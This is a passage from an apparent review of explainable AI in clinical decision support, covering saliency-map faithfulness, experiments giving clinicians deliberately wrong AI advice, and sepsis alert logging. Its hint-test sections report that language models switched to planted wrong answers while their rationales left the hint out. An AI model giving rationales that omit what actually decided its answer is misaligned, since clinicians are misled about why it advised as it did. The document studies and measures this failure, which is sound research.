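In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared heat maps with areas that radiologists had outlined on chest X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that they tested seven methods on three types of network and trained an ensemble of 30 networks for each combination. The X-rays came from the public CheXpert collection, and the test covered ten findings, including an enlarged heart and air around the lung. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* summarizes the results. Grad-CAM did better than the other methods, but the maps from all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. The same paper describes a study by Arun and colleagues, who tried eight methods on pneumonia and air around the lung and concluded that heat maps need more scrutiny before anyone uses them in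 high-risk medical imaging.

These results are a good reason not to use a heat map to locate an abnormality, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents a chest X-ray classifier with a built-in explanation, gives the example of an enlarged heart. A radiologist outlines the whole heart, while a heat map may highlight only the edges that most affected the network's output. The map then scores badly even if it describes the network accurately.

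An unfaithful map can also score well. Suppose a network detects fractures from the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray. A map that highlights the letters is faithful, but a map that highlights the bones would match a radiologist's outline better and look more sensible.

*CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* combined several tests on scans from 47 patients. It compared the share of each map that fell inside the lesion with the lesion's share of the image, because an uninformative map would still put 5% of its colour in a lesion covering 5% of the scan. It also used deletion and weight randomisation to check that the maps reflected the model. The paper states that these tests do not prove that the maps identify clinically meaningful structures.

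### Misleading hints

Hospitals usually cannot inspect or randomise the weights of a commercial language model, but researchers can still test it by changing its input. They ask a question, record the answer, and ask again with a misleading hint. If the answer switches to match the hint and the rationale doesn't mention the hint, the rationale has left out something that determined the answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) outlines the history of such tests. Turpin and colleagues (2023) put cues into the worked examples before a question, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers but never appeared in the stated reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) changed the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning does not change its answer, the reasoning probably did not determine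 the answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a medical version of this test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*. They tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, first without a hint and then with a line naming a wrong option as the correct answer.

| | Correct without a hint | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the hint |
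|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | 65 points | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | 74 points | Almost never |

Following the hint is a failure of judgement, but it is not in itself unfaithful. A clinician knows to discount the answer if the rationale says that the user supplied it, but without that disclosure the rationale looks like an independent medical argument for the wrong option. In a hospital, the hint might be a referral letter that suggests the wrong diagnosis. Being open about the hint did not make Claude much less likely to follow it, so disclosure protects the patient only if somebody reads the rationale and acts on it. The researchers used a keyword search to find mentions of the hint, which may have missed subtle ones.

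In a separate experiment, the team gave the models three worked examples in which the correct answer was always option B. On questions where B was wrong, the models picked B only 1% to 2% of the time. No rationale mentioned the pattern, but this omission did not make the rationales unfaithful, because the pattern had almost no effect on the answers.

Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that uses seven kinds of hint. It measures whether medical models answer correctly, acknowledge the hint and resist it when it is misleading. No model combined good performance with safety.

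Researchers dispute how much hint tests prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply whose title claims that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Both the hint and the stated medical argument might influence the model's answer, which would make the rationale incomplete but not false. *Lie to Me* also distinguishes faithfulness about hints from the faithfulness of reasoning in general, but it cites work that found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary use too. Hint tests show that a rationale can read well yet omit the factor that decided the answer, but a clinician can't infer from them how often the rationale for a routine sepsis assessment is wrong.

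### Changed patient details

A test closer to clinical practice is to change a fact about the patient, such as their age or a scan result, and ask the model for advice again. If the advice changes but the rationale cites only facts that stayed the same, the rationale omits the reason for the change. If the rationale describes the scan as decisive but the advice stays the same without it, the rationale overstates the scan's importance.

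To test faithfulness, Afolabi and colleagues told the models to give up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer.

The other 90% of the reasons may still have mattered, because examination questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One of the team's examples describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells. A doctor could recognise Chediak-Higashi syndrome without the silver hair, but would be right to mention it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that deleting one step at a time gives only a lower limit on how much the steps mattered.

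The researchers put more emphasis on their finding that deleting steps corrected a larger share of the models' wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. They regard this as likely but not definitive evidence of unfaithfulness. The evidence is thin. ChatGPT answered 92 of the 100 questions correctly, so its share of wrong answers corrected is based on only eight questions, and deleting steps lowered its overall accuracy by two points. For Claude and Gemini, the difference between the two shares could easily be due to chance.

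Bedi and colleagues (2025), whose study the same paper summarises, replaced the correct option in examination questions with "None of the Other Answers". Accuracy fell substantially in every model they tested, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiar patterns. But accuracy may also have fallen because rejecting every other option is harder than recognising the right one, and the study did not test the models' rationales.

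Expert review cannot replace these experiments. Five physicians rated the three models' replies to 30 questions from patients and flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. They could judge whether a reply was consistent and medically correct, but they could not tell which facts the model had used to produce it.

### Whether cited sources support the answer

Cited sources give the reader something outside the model to check. *From principles to practice*, a paper on how hospitals should govern clinical AI, argues that for language models, being able to trace a statement to its source is often more useful than feature attribution. It recommends linking statements to identifiable documents and keeping retrieved text distinct from the model's own synthesis.

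A reviewer can test an answer by splitting it into single claims and reading the passage cited for each. Suppose an answer about a kidney infection contains ten claims, eight of them with references. The reviewer finds that six of the cited passages support their claims, one is about a different group of patients, and one gives a different dose. The vendor could report that 75% of the citations are sound, or that 60% of the claims have support. Both figures give a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong remark about how common the infection is, although the wrong dose matters more.

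Some systems attach references after writing an answer, so a cited passage may support the recommended dose without being its source. A tester can check this by changing the dose in the retrieved passage from 5 to 3 milligrams per kilogram and running the question again. If the answer still gives 5, the dose did not come from that passage. If it changes to 3, the citation is faithful, but the system would also repeat an error in a source.

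Checking claims one by one also doesn't reveal what the answer leaves out. Each sentence may have a sound reference even though the answer omits the patient's kidney failure. *From principles to practice* warns that a persuasive narrative can seem clinically coherent even when its factual basis is incomplete, and suggests that software should sometimes refuse to answer or ask for more information.

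### Whether validation should carry the weight

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current methods cannot justify decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the reasoning, a clinician who sees one explanation for one patient often can't tell whether it is sensible, and falls back on intuition. If a heat map covers a kidney, the clinician assumes that the network recognised the kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same place. Across many patients, explanations can still reveal what a model tends to rely on. For individual decisions, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely mainly on validation, which means measuring how well the model performs on new patients, including patients at other hospitals.

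Ghassemi had made a related argument in a 2020 talk, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She said doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of the population in its training data. She recommended using explanations to audit models for flaws and bias.

Doctors already prescribe some treatments, such as metformin for diabetes, because trials have shown that they work, although nobody fully understands how. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) found this argument in their review of 34 publications, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. The publications were divided on whether clinical AI must be explainable and showed no trend over time.

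One objection is that evidence about a model transfers less well to new settings than evidence about a drug. Blackman and Veerapen cite a model that outperformed eye specialists during development but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Hospitals therefore have to repeat the validation with their own patients and equipment. Explanations would not necessarily have solved the problem. Blackman and Veerapen reply that clinicians can detect poor transfer by examining how developers built and tested a model, and that a wrong output can come with a rational-looking explanation.

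Cinà and colleagues object that the argument applies mostly to images. Unlike a pixel, a glucose level means something by itself, so a clinician can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. The clinician might also notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. The objection is fair, but these checks are better for finding errors than for ruling them out. An absurd reason justifies a closer look, because either the model or the explanation may be at fault. The output can still be wrong when the reason is sensible, and the model may not have used that reason.

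Hatherley and colleagues question whether an explanation has to reproduce the model's calculation. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and other people rely on them anyway. Scientists also learn from simplified models that are false. On this view, an explanation is useful if it helps a clinician predict how the output would change with different inputs. The comparison with human experts shows that medicine tolerates unfaithful explanations, but it does not show that they are safe. Predicting how the output would change is also a test of faithfulness. An explanation that correctly ranks inputs by how much the output changes when each is missing passes this test at least partly, while a heat map that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised fails it.

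Using explanations to debug models is less disputed. Cinà and colleagues call the choice between explanation and validation a false dichotomy, because developers can use explanations to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. Debugging also depends less on any single explanation being right. If 300 of 500 heat maps highlight the word "portable" on the X-rays, the developer has found a likely fault even if some of the maps are wrong.

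Normal-looking maps are less informative. Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations, but they cite a finding by Adebayo and coauthors that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on a misleading correlation. A developer who sees nothing odd in 500 maps therefore can't conclude that the model is sound. If something does look odd, the developer can check it without trusting the maps, by covering the word on each X-ray and rerunning the network to see whether the scores change.

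## Testing whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Even an explanation that is faithful to the model may not affect whether a clinician follows the model's advice. Researchers test this by giving clinicians some wrong advice and counting how often they reject it with and without an explanation.

### Comparing advice with and without an explanation

In the most informative design, clinicians judge some cases alone, some with the AI's advice, and some with the advice plus an explanation. The experimenters know the right answer to every case and deliberately make some of the advice wrong. They use the cases judged alone to estimate how often clinicians would have made the same mistakes without AI. They then compare plain advice with explained advice to measure the explanation's effect.

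Average accuracy can rise even when explanations make clinicians less likely to reject wrong advice. Suppose clinicians make a yes-or-no decision about each of 100 patients, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, the clinicians follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so they decide correctly for 66 patients (56 by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice). Explanations make all the advice more persuasive, so the clinicians follow 80% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice, and decide correctly for 64 + 6 = 70 patients. Accuracy rises by four points, but the number of times they accept wrong advice also rises, from 10 to 14. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well clinicians tell right advice from wrong, halves from 20 points to 10.

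Reported trust has the same weakness, because clinicians who find all the advice more persuasive will probably also say that they trust it more.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Even a clear gain would not have shown whether the heat maps helped the surgeons spot the AI's mistakes or only made them more likely to agree with it.

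Experimenters can also keep the advice and falsify the explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes ten such cases. The researchers shuffled the patient's features and the contribution assigned to each, and asked experts to check that the results did not happen to describe a rare but plausible patient. The physicians did not know that the explanations were false. A false explanation should make physicians less confident in the dose only if they read it, rather than just notice that it is there.

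### Heat maps that exposed a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment with deliberately biased advice in *JAMA* in 2023. *The Hospitalist* reports that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part. Each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients with acute respiratory failure, with their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present.

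The first two vignettes had no AI advice and established a baseline. Six others came with an AI model's predictions, and one came with the opinion of an imaginary colleague. Clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions alone (231) or with heat maps (226).

The predictions came from a standard model and from models that the team had trained to be biased. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anybody aged 80 or over. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heat maps highlighted the bones of the chest, where low density is a sign of age. A clinician could therefore see from the maps that the model had not based its prediction on the lungs, which was its real fault.

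Clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps reduced this loss by about a fifth, but Healthcare Dive notes that the improvement was not statistically significant. The loss came mostly from lower specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom clinicians correctly identify as not having it.

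Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the result surprised the researchers, who had made the faults obvious and expected participants to notice them and disregard the predictions. In the University of Michigan's account, she says clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys, and she calls for better tools. Her co-author Jenna Wiens had hoped explanations could limit the harm from models that learn shortcuts, such as treating women as low-risk for heart failure because doctors had underdiagnosed the condition in women.

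A heat map over the spine discredits the model's prediction without showing whether the patient has pneumonia, which may be a simpler reason why the maps helped so little. A clinician who was already unsure still has to choose, with a high score on the screen and no new evidence against pneumonia.

The experiment was an online survey, its participants were younger than average, and it tested only heat maps. It doesn't rule out a small benefit, but it shows that a hospital can't count on a faithful heat map to protect patients from a badly biased model.

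### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a more realistic setting, a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physician chose again.

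The researchers invented all the recommendations. They defined an unsafe one as an extreme overdose or underdose of either drug, and specialists who were not in the experiment checked that the scenarios were credible. In one scenario, the AI recommended a dramatic increase in the vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe so that physicians would start with some trust in the system.

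The team asked the physicians whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe ones and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for unsafe advice, but that figure also counts physicians who let the dose through and asked for a senior opinion.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of the 76 would have reached the patient. Festor and colleagues accept that their strict definition of unsafe may make physicians look better at stopping bad advice than they are, since an extreme dose is easier to recognise than one that is moderately wrong. Stopping a safe recommendation isn't always a mistake, because nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient with sepsis, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

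Physicians can also reject advice and still be swayed by it, which a count of stopped recommendations would miss. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The difference arose partly because the unsafe doses were further from what the physicians had planned, which left more room for a shift.

The screen displayed four explanations beside every recommendation:

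- how much better the model rated the dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

Every physician saw all four explanations every time, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations raised or lowered the 83%. It does offer some evidence on whether physicians used them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians whose eye movements they could record. These physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe scenarios and 704 times in safe ones, and almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, a difference that could be due to chance in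 a sample this small.

Festor and colleagues add that the physicians did not look back at the monitor or the chart more often after unsafe advice. The physicians seem to have recognised a bad dose mostly by comparing it with what they would have given. An explanation might matter more for plausible errors, which this experiment did not include.

Colleagues also influenced the decision. After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had intended to stop the unsafe dose then agreed to let it through.

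### Negotiating with sepsis advice

Clinicians can do more with a treatment recommendation than accept or reject it. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients from a hospital database. The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a model that was trained on past patients' data to find which combination of fluid and vasopressor doses was associated with the best survival. The team chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done.

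Each clinician treated one patient without AI and three with it. The recommendation appeared once as text only, once with a chart of the five inputs that contributed most, and once with a chart of alternative treatments. The researchers then grouped the clinicians by how they had responded:

| Response | Clinicians | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | The advice never changed their decision |
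| Negotiate | 12 | They took some parts of the advice and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | They followed the whole recommendation or none of it |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The largest group of clinicians negotiated, agreeing with the advice on one drug but not the other in 14 of their 36 decisions with AI. One clinician did not object to a vasopressor but would have started with fluids and waited a couple of hours to see whether they worked. Software that offers only "accept" and "reject" could not accurately record that decision.

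Compared with text alone, the chart of inputs raised clinicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and their reported confidence by 1.08 points. But they chose the same overall treatment as the model about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation chose the same treatment as the model 33% of the time.

An explanation could still affect whether a clinician accepted the advice in an individual case. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, one clinician rejected the advice because they could not see why a low level of urea in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors. The cases had no agreed right answer, so nobody can say whether that was a good decision. The study therefore shows how clinicians use treatment advice, but not how often they follow it when it is wrong.

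### Explanations from language models

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4, with its mistakes left in. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning.

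| Format of the advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

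Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation (last column). This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that showing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Some of the 12.2 points must also come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

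The team tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still did better than the other formats in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It no longer had a significant advantage when the team kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. The team points out that this comparison removes the cases where AI support made the biggest difference.

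The 80% for ranked lists is surprising because a list of alternatives should make it easier to abandon a wrong first choice. The cases may explain this figure more than the format does. GPT-4 was wrong about seven patients when it produced a list, five when it gave only a diagnosis and four when it reasoned step by step, so the groups faced different errors. The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter less than it should. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong but the explanation was correct, radiologists still followed that diagnosis 63.3% of the time.

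An older trial suggests that physicians also fail to use good advice from language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial, published in 2024, in which researchers gave 50 physicians up to six written cases. Physicians with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Some physicians may have rejected correct suggestions, and others may not have asked the questions that would have produced them.

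### Comparing rates of wrong acceptance and wrong override

The share of wrong advice that clinicians follow is hard to interpret without knowing what they would have done alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of respiratory failure like those in the *JAMA* experiment. The clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when shown inaccurate predictions. The inaccurate predictions therefore added about 12 mistakes per 100 decisions to the 38 that clinicians would have made anyway.

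The radiologists' 30% needs the same correction, because some of them would have reached GPT-4's wrong diagnosis unaided. The intensive-care physicians let only 17% of unsafe doses through, but the errors were extreme. Clinicians in the Nairobi clinics appeared to follow 58% of harmful advice, but this probably overstates how much the model misled them. The differences between these rates probably depend more on how easy the errors were to spot than on the software's explanations.

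Wrong overrides are even harder to compare because their consequences differ. Intensive-care physicians stopped 29% of safe doses, but a physician who stops a safe dose may give another that is just as good. Nairobi clinicians ignored 78% of beneficial advice, which meant giving up its benefit.

### Whether explanations calibrate trust

None of these experiments clearly supports the claim, common among supporters of explanations, that explanations calibrate trust. If clinicians came to rely on advice when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice should widen. The *JAMA* heat maps came closest to this result, with small improvements for both the standard and the biased models. Sivaraman and colleagues found higher ratings without a change in behaviour, and the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were no better at rejecting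 wrong diagnoses.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations are a poor substitute for such tests. Physicians in the eye-tracking study rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between a physician's rating of each type of explanation and how much they looked at it. A vendor could truthfully report that clinicians value its explanations even if they had no effect on safety.

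*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations. That seems a fair reading. Most of the experiments were small or tested only one or two kinds of explanation, so some explanations could still work. A hospital should therefore ask for results showing how clinicians performed when the advice was wrong before it treats an explanation as a safeguard.

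### Asking for the clinician's judgement first

A hospital could instead require clinicians to record their own decision before they see the advice. This would make them think about the patient independently, and it would show when the advice changed their minds.

The intensive-care physicians recorded their doses first, and they still changed their prescriptions for 46% of patients after seeing the recommendation. But Festor and colleagues had no group that saw the recommendation first, so their experiment cannot show whether recording a dose first kept any physicians from accepting wrong advice.

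Clinicians who settle on a treatment before considering the AI's advice might wrongly override it more often. In Sivaraman and colleagues' study, the seven clinicians who ignored the advice had usually chosen a treatment already, and they criticised the recommendation without reconsidering their own plan. AHRQ also warns that clinicians may check an AI's output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspect.

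The extra time would depend on the task. If a nurse took 30 seconds to record a judgement before each of San Diego's 235 monthly sepsis alerts, the total would be about two hours a month. Keeping that judgement independent would be harder, because a question about sepsis that appears only when the model has raised an alert reveals the model's answer. The software would also have to ask about patients without alerts, which could multiply the work many times.

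### Showing uncertainty

Software can also tell clinicians how reliable its advice is, either overall or for a particular patient. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested information about overall reliability against two kinds of explanation. Of 121 participants, 39 saw the model's performance characteristics, 39 saw how much each feature contributed, and 43 saw examples. Average sensitivity was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all three groups, compared with 0.10 when participants used a conventional prediction rule.

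A short statement of the model's performance therefore helped participants find about as many infections as an explanation did, and it would take little time to read. But sensitivity over all cases doesn't show how the participants handled the AI's mistakes. Knowing that a model is right 90% of the time also doesn't help a clinician tell which 10% of its advice to reject.

The chart of alternative treatments in Sivaraman and colleagues' study came closer to showing uncertainty about an individual patient. It compared five treatments by the model's predicted outcomes and by how often clinicians had chosen each. One clinician chose fluids instead of a vasopressor because of the chart. Others worried that it would steer beginners towards common mistakes. Clinicians rated cases 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale with this chart than without AI.

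More detailed answers also take longer to read. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4's plain answers averaged 63 words, its step-by-step reasoning 189 and its ranked lists 209. Reading the extra 126 words of reasoning would take about half a minute at an ordinary speed, which may be acceptable for a difficult scan but not for every alert on a busy ward.

### Withholding doubtful advice

The most direct way to keep clinicians from accepting wrong advice is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this selective prediction. They have often tested it by simulation, assuming that clinicians who receive no advice decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption by hiding wrong predictions from 134 of their 259 clinicians. In place of each wrong prediction, these clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you", but they still saw predictions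 for the patient's other possible conditions. The other 125 saw every prediction.

| | Without AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Difficulty rating (1 to 4) | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.27 |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the AI's wrong predictions. This could be a poor tradeoff in respiratory failure, where undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment, according to Jabbour and colleagues.

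They suggest two possible causes. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

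The experiment also tested withholding under unusually favorable conditions. The team used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the software withheld every wrong prediction and only a few right ones. Hospital software would not have the diagnoses, so it would show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the right ones.

Hiding advice adds no reading time, but the clinician then has to assess the case unaided, which, judging by the difficulty ratings, feels harder than it would without AI. If a sepsis model such as COMPOSER marks an unfamiliar patient as indeterminate, a busy nurse may misread that as "probably not sepsis".

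## What the log must record

In the experiments on wrong advice, the researchers knew what each clinician saw, when they saw it and what they decided. A hospital that reviews a sepsis alert months later has only what its software stored. If the software did not keep the lactate result the model used, or the time the alert appeared on a screen, nobody can reliably recover them later.

### One sepsis alert, field by field

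The entry below is for an invented alert in an emergency department. The model scored the patient at 14:00. A nurse saw the alert at 14:41 and dismissed it, but a physician ordered treatment for sepsis at 15:20.

| Field | Example | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input values as they stood | Lactate 4.1, heart rate 118, with times of measurement | Did the model use a wrong or outdated value? |
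| Model and threshold version | Model 3.2, threshold 0.60 | Would the same patient have triggered an alert last month? |
| Output | Score 0.71 at 14:00, alert raised | Was this a borderline case? |
| Explanation as displayed | "Lactate, heart rate, white cell count" | What reasons did the nurse have on the screen? |
| User and role | Nurse 2207, emergency department | Could this person order treatment? |
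| Time shown and time answered | 14:41:10 and 14:41:16 | Did the delay come before or after somebody saw the alert? |
| Response | "No infection suspected" | Did the nurse reject the alert or leave it unanswered? |
| Action taken | Cultures and antibiotics ordered at 15:20 | Did the patient's care match the response? |
| Reason | "Values due to recent surgery" | Did the nurse cite something the model had not taken into account? |
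| Link to later outcome | Hospital visit number | Did the patient have sepsis? |

The log needs its own copy of the input values because hospitals correct their charts. Suppose the laboratory discovers that somebody mishandled a sample and changes the lactate from 4.1 to 1.4. A reviewer who opens the chart a month later sees a normal lactate and may conclude that the model made a mistake. If the log recorded the original 4.1, the reviewer can trace the problem to the sample.

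The log should record the alert threshold alongside the model version. If the hospital lowers the threshold from 0.60 to 0.50, nurses will see more alerts and probably override more of them, even though the model has not changed. The version number matters even more when hospitals adapt a shared model to their own patients. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026) warn in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* that this produces many local variants that are hard to trace.

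The log must also store the explanation as it appeared on the screen. A feature's contribution depends on the patients the software uses for comparison, so if the vendor has changed that group, recalculating the explanation later could give a different result.

The log needs separate fields for response and action because the two can differ. The example would appear as an override in a log of clicks but as an acceptance in a log of orders. Both fields are needed to show that the nurse and the physician reached different conclusions, and even together they don't show whether the physician knew about the alert.

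MedLog, the logging format that Noori and colleagues propose, has nine core fields: header, model, user, target, inputs, artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback. These are broad enough for any medical AI, so a hospital using MedLog for sepsis alerts should check that its log can record the threshold, the display time and the eventual treatment.

### Overrides without a button press

Clinicians often reject advice without recording the decision in the software, which makes the override implicit. An analyst then has to infer the clinician's response from what happened next.

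For sepsis, the analyst might count an alert as followed if someone orders blood cultures and antibiotics within three hours of its display, and as overridden otherwise. Suppose nobody clicked on any of 100 alerts, and both orders followed within one hour for 20 patients, within three hours for 35 and within six hours for 45. The override rate is then 80%, 65% or 55%, depending on the window. A short window misclassifies a physician who was waiting for a second lactate result as having rejected the alert, while a long one includes treatment unrelated to the alert.

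Some cases are neither acceptances nor overrides. If the patient was already on antibiotics when the alert appeared, most of what it recommended had already been done. If the physician ordered cultures but no antibiotics, that may be a modification. The orders look the same whether the physician never saw the alert or saw it and disagreed, so the analyst should not infer an override unless the log records when the alert was displayed.

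The log should therefore keep the orders and their times, and store the inferred label separately with the rule that produced it, so that another analyst can try a different rule. These records can also show responses for which the interface has no button. Noori and colleagues found that laboratory testing increased after deterioration alerts in intensive care. But patients who trigger such alerts are likely to be sicker, so clinicians might have ordered some of those tests anyway.

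### Alerts that nobody saw

In the hours after a nurse's answer mutes the San Diego alert, the model may keep producing high scores. If the log contains only displayed alerts, a patient who deteriorates while the alert is muted looks the same as one whose scores stayed low.

A hospital investigating an untreated case of sepsis needs to know whether the score was too low, the model marked the patient as indeterminate, a network failure kept the alert from arriving, or the alert was waiting in a chart that nobody opened. A low score calls for work on the model, while an unopened chart calls for a change in how the alert reaches staff. The software should therefore log every score, whether it produced an alert, whether the alert appeared and, if it didn't, why not.

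Another reason to record patients without alerts is that nobody could otherwise calculate the model's sensitivity. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a log of only alerts would contain the 24 septic patients whom the model flagged but not the 6 whom it missed.

MedLog can reduce the volume of data by sampling entries according to risk, but sampling low-risk patients can hide these misses. If the hospital in the example keeps entries for a random one in ten of the 880 patients without alerts, it will more likely than not keep none of the 6 misses. It would be safer to keep a short record of the scores, model version and visit number for every patient, and to sample only the full entries.

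### What response time shows about scrutiny

The nurse in the example answered six seconds after the alert appeared, which is long enough to read a score and three reasons but hardly long enough to check them against the chart. The nurse may still have decided carefully, for example after examining the patient ten minutes earlier.

A reviewer can learn even less from a long response time, because a nurse who leaves the alert open to answer the phone produces the same entry as one who studies the laboratory results. Response time is the longest that someone could have spent reading an alert before answering it, and they may have spent less.

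The upper limit is most useful for long answers. The step-by-step reasoning in the radiology experiment would take about 45 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. A clinician who accepts such an answer after five seconds has not read all of it. Logging which parts of the chart the clinician opened before responding would be better evidence of checking, although it wouldn't show how they interpreted the information.

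Measurements in seconds also require synchronised clocks. If the display time comes from a hospital computer and the response time from a vendor's server whose clock is ten seconds behind, a nurse who responds after six seconds will appear to have responded four seconds before the alert appeared.

### The feedback message in CDS Hooks

The record software and the sepsis model may come from different companies, in which case the nurse's response has to travel from one to the other. HL7's *CDS Hooks*, a specification from an organisation that sets standards for health data, describes how. When the nurse opens a chart, the record software sends a request to the decision support service. The service returns its advice as one or more "cards", and can include a list of reasons for rejecting each card. Once the nurse has responded, the record software can send back a feedback message that contains:

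- the card's identifier
- the outcome, which is either "accepted" or "overridden"
- the identifiers of any suggestions that the user accepted
- a reason for the override and a comment, both optional
- the time at which the user acted.

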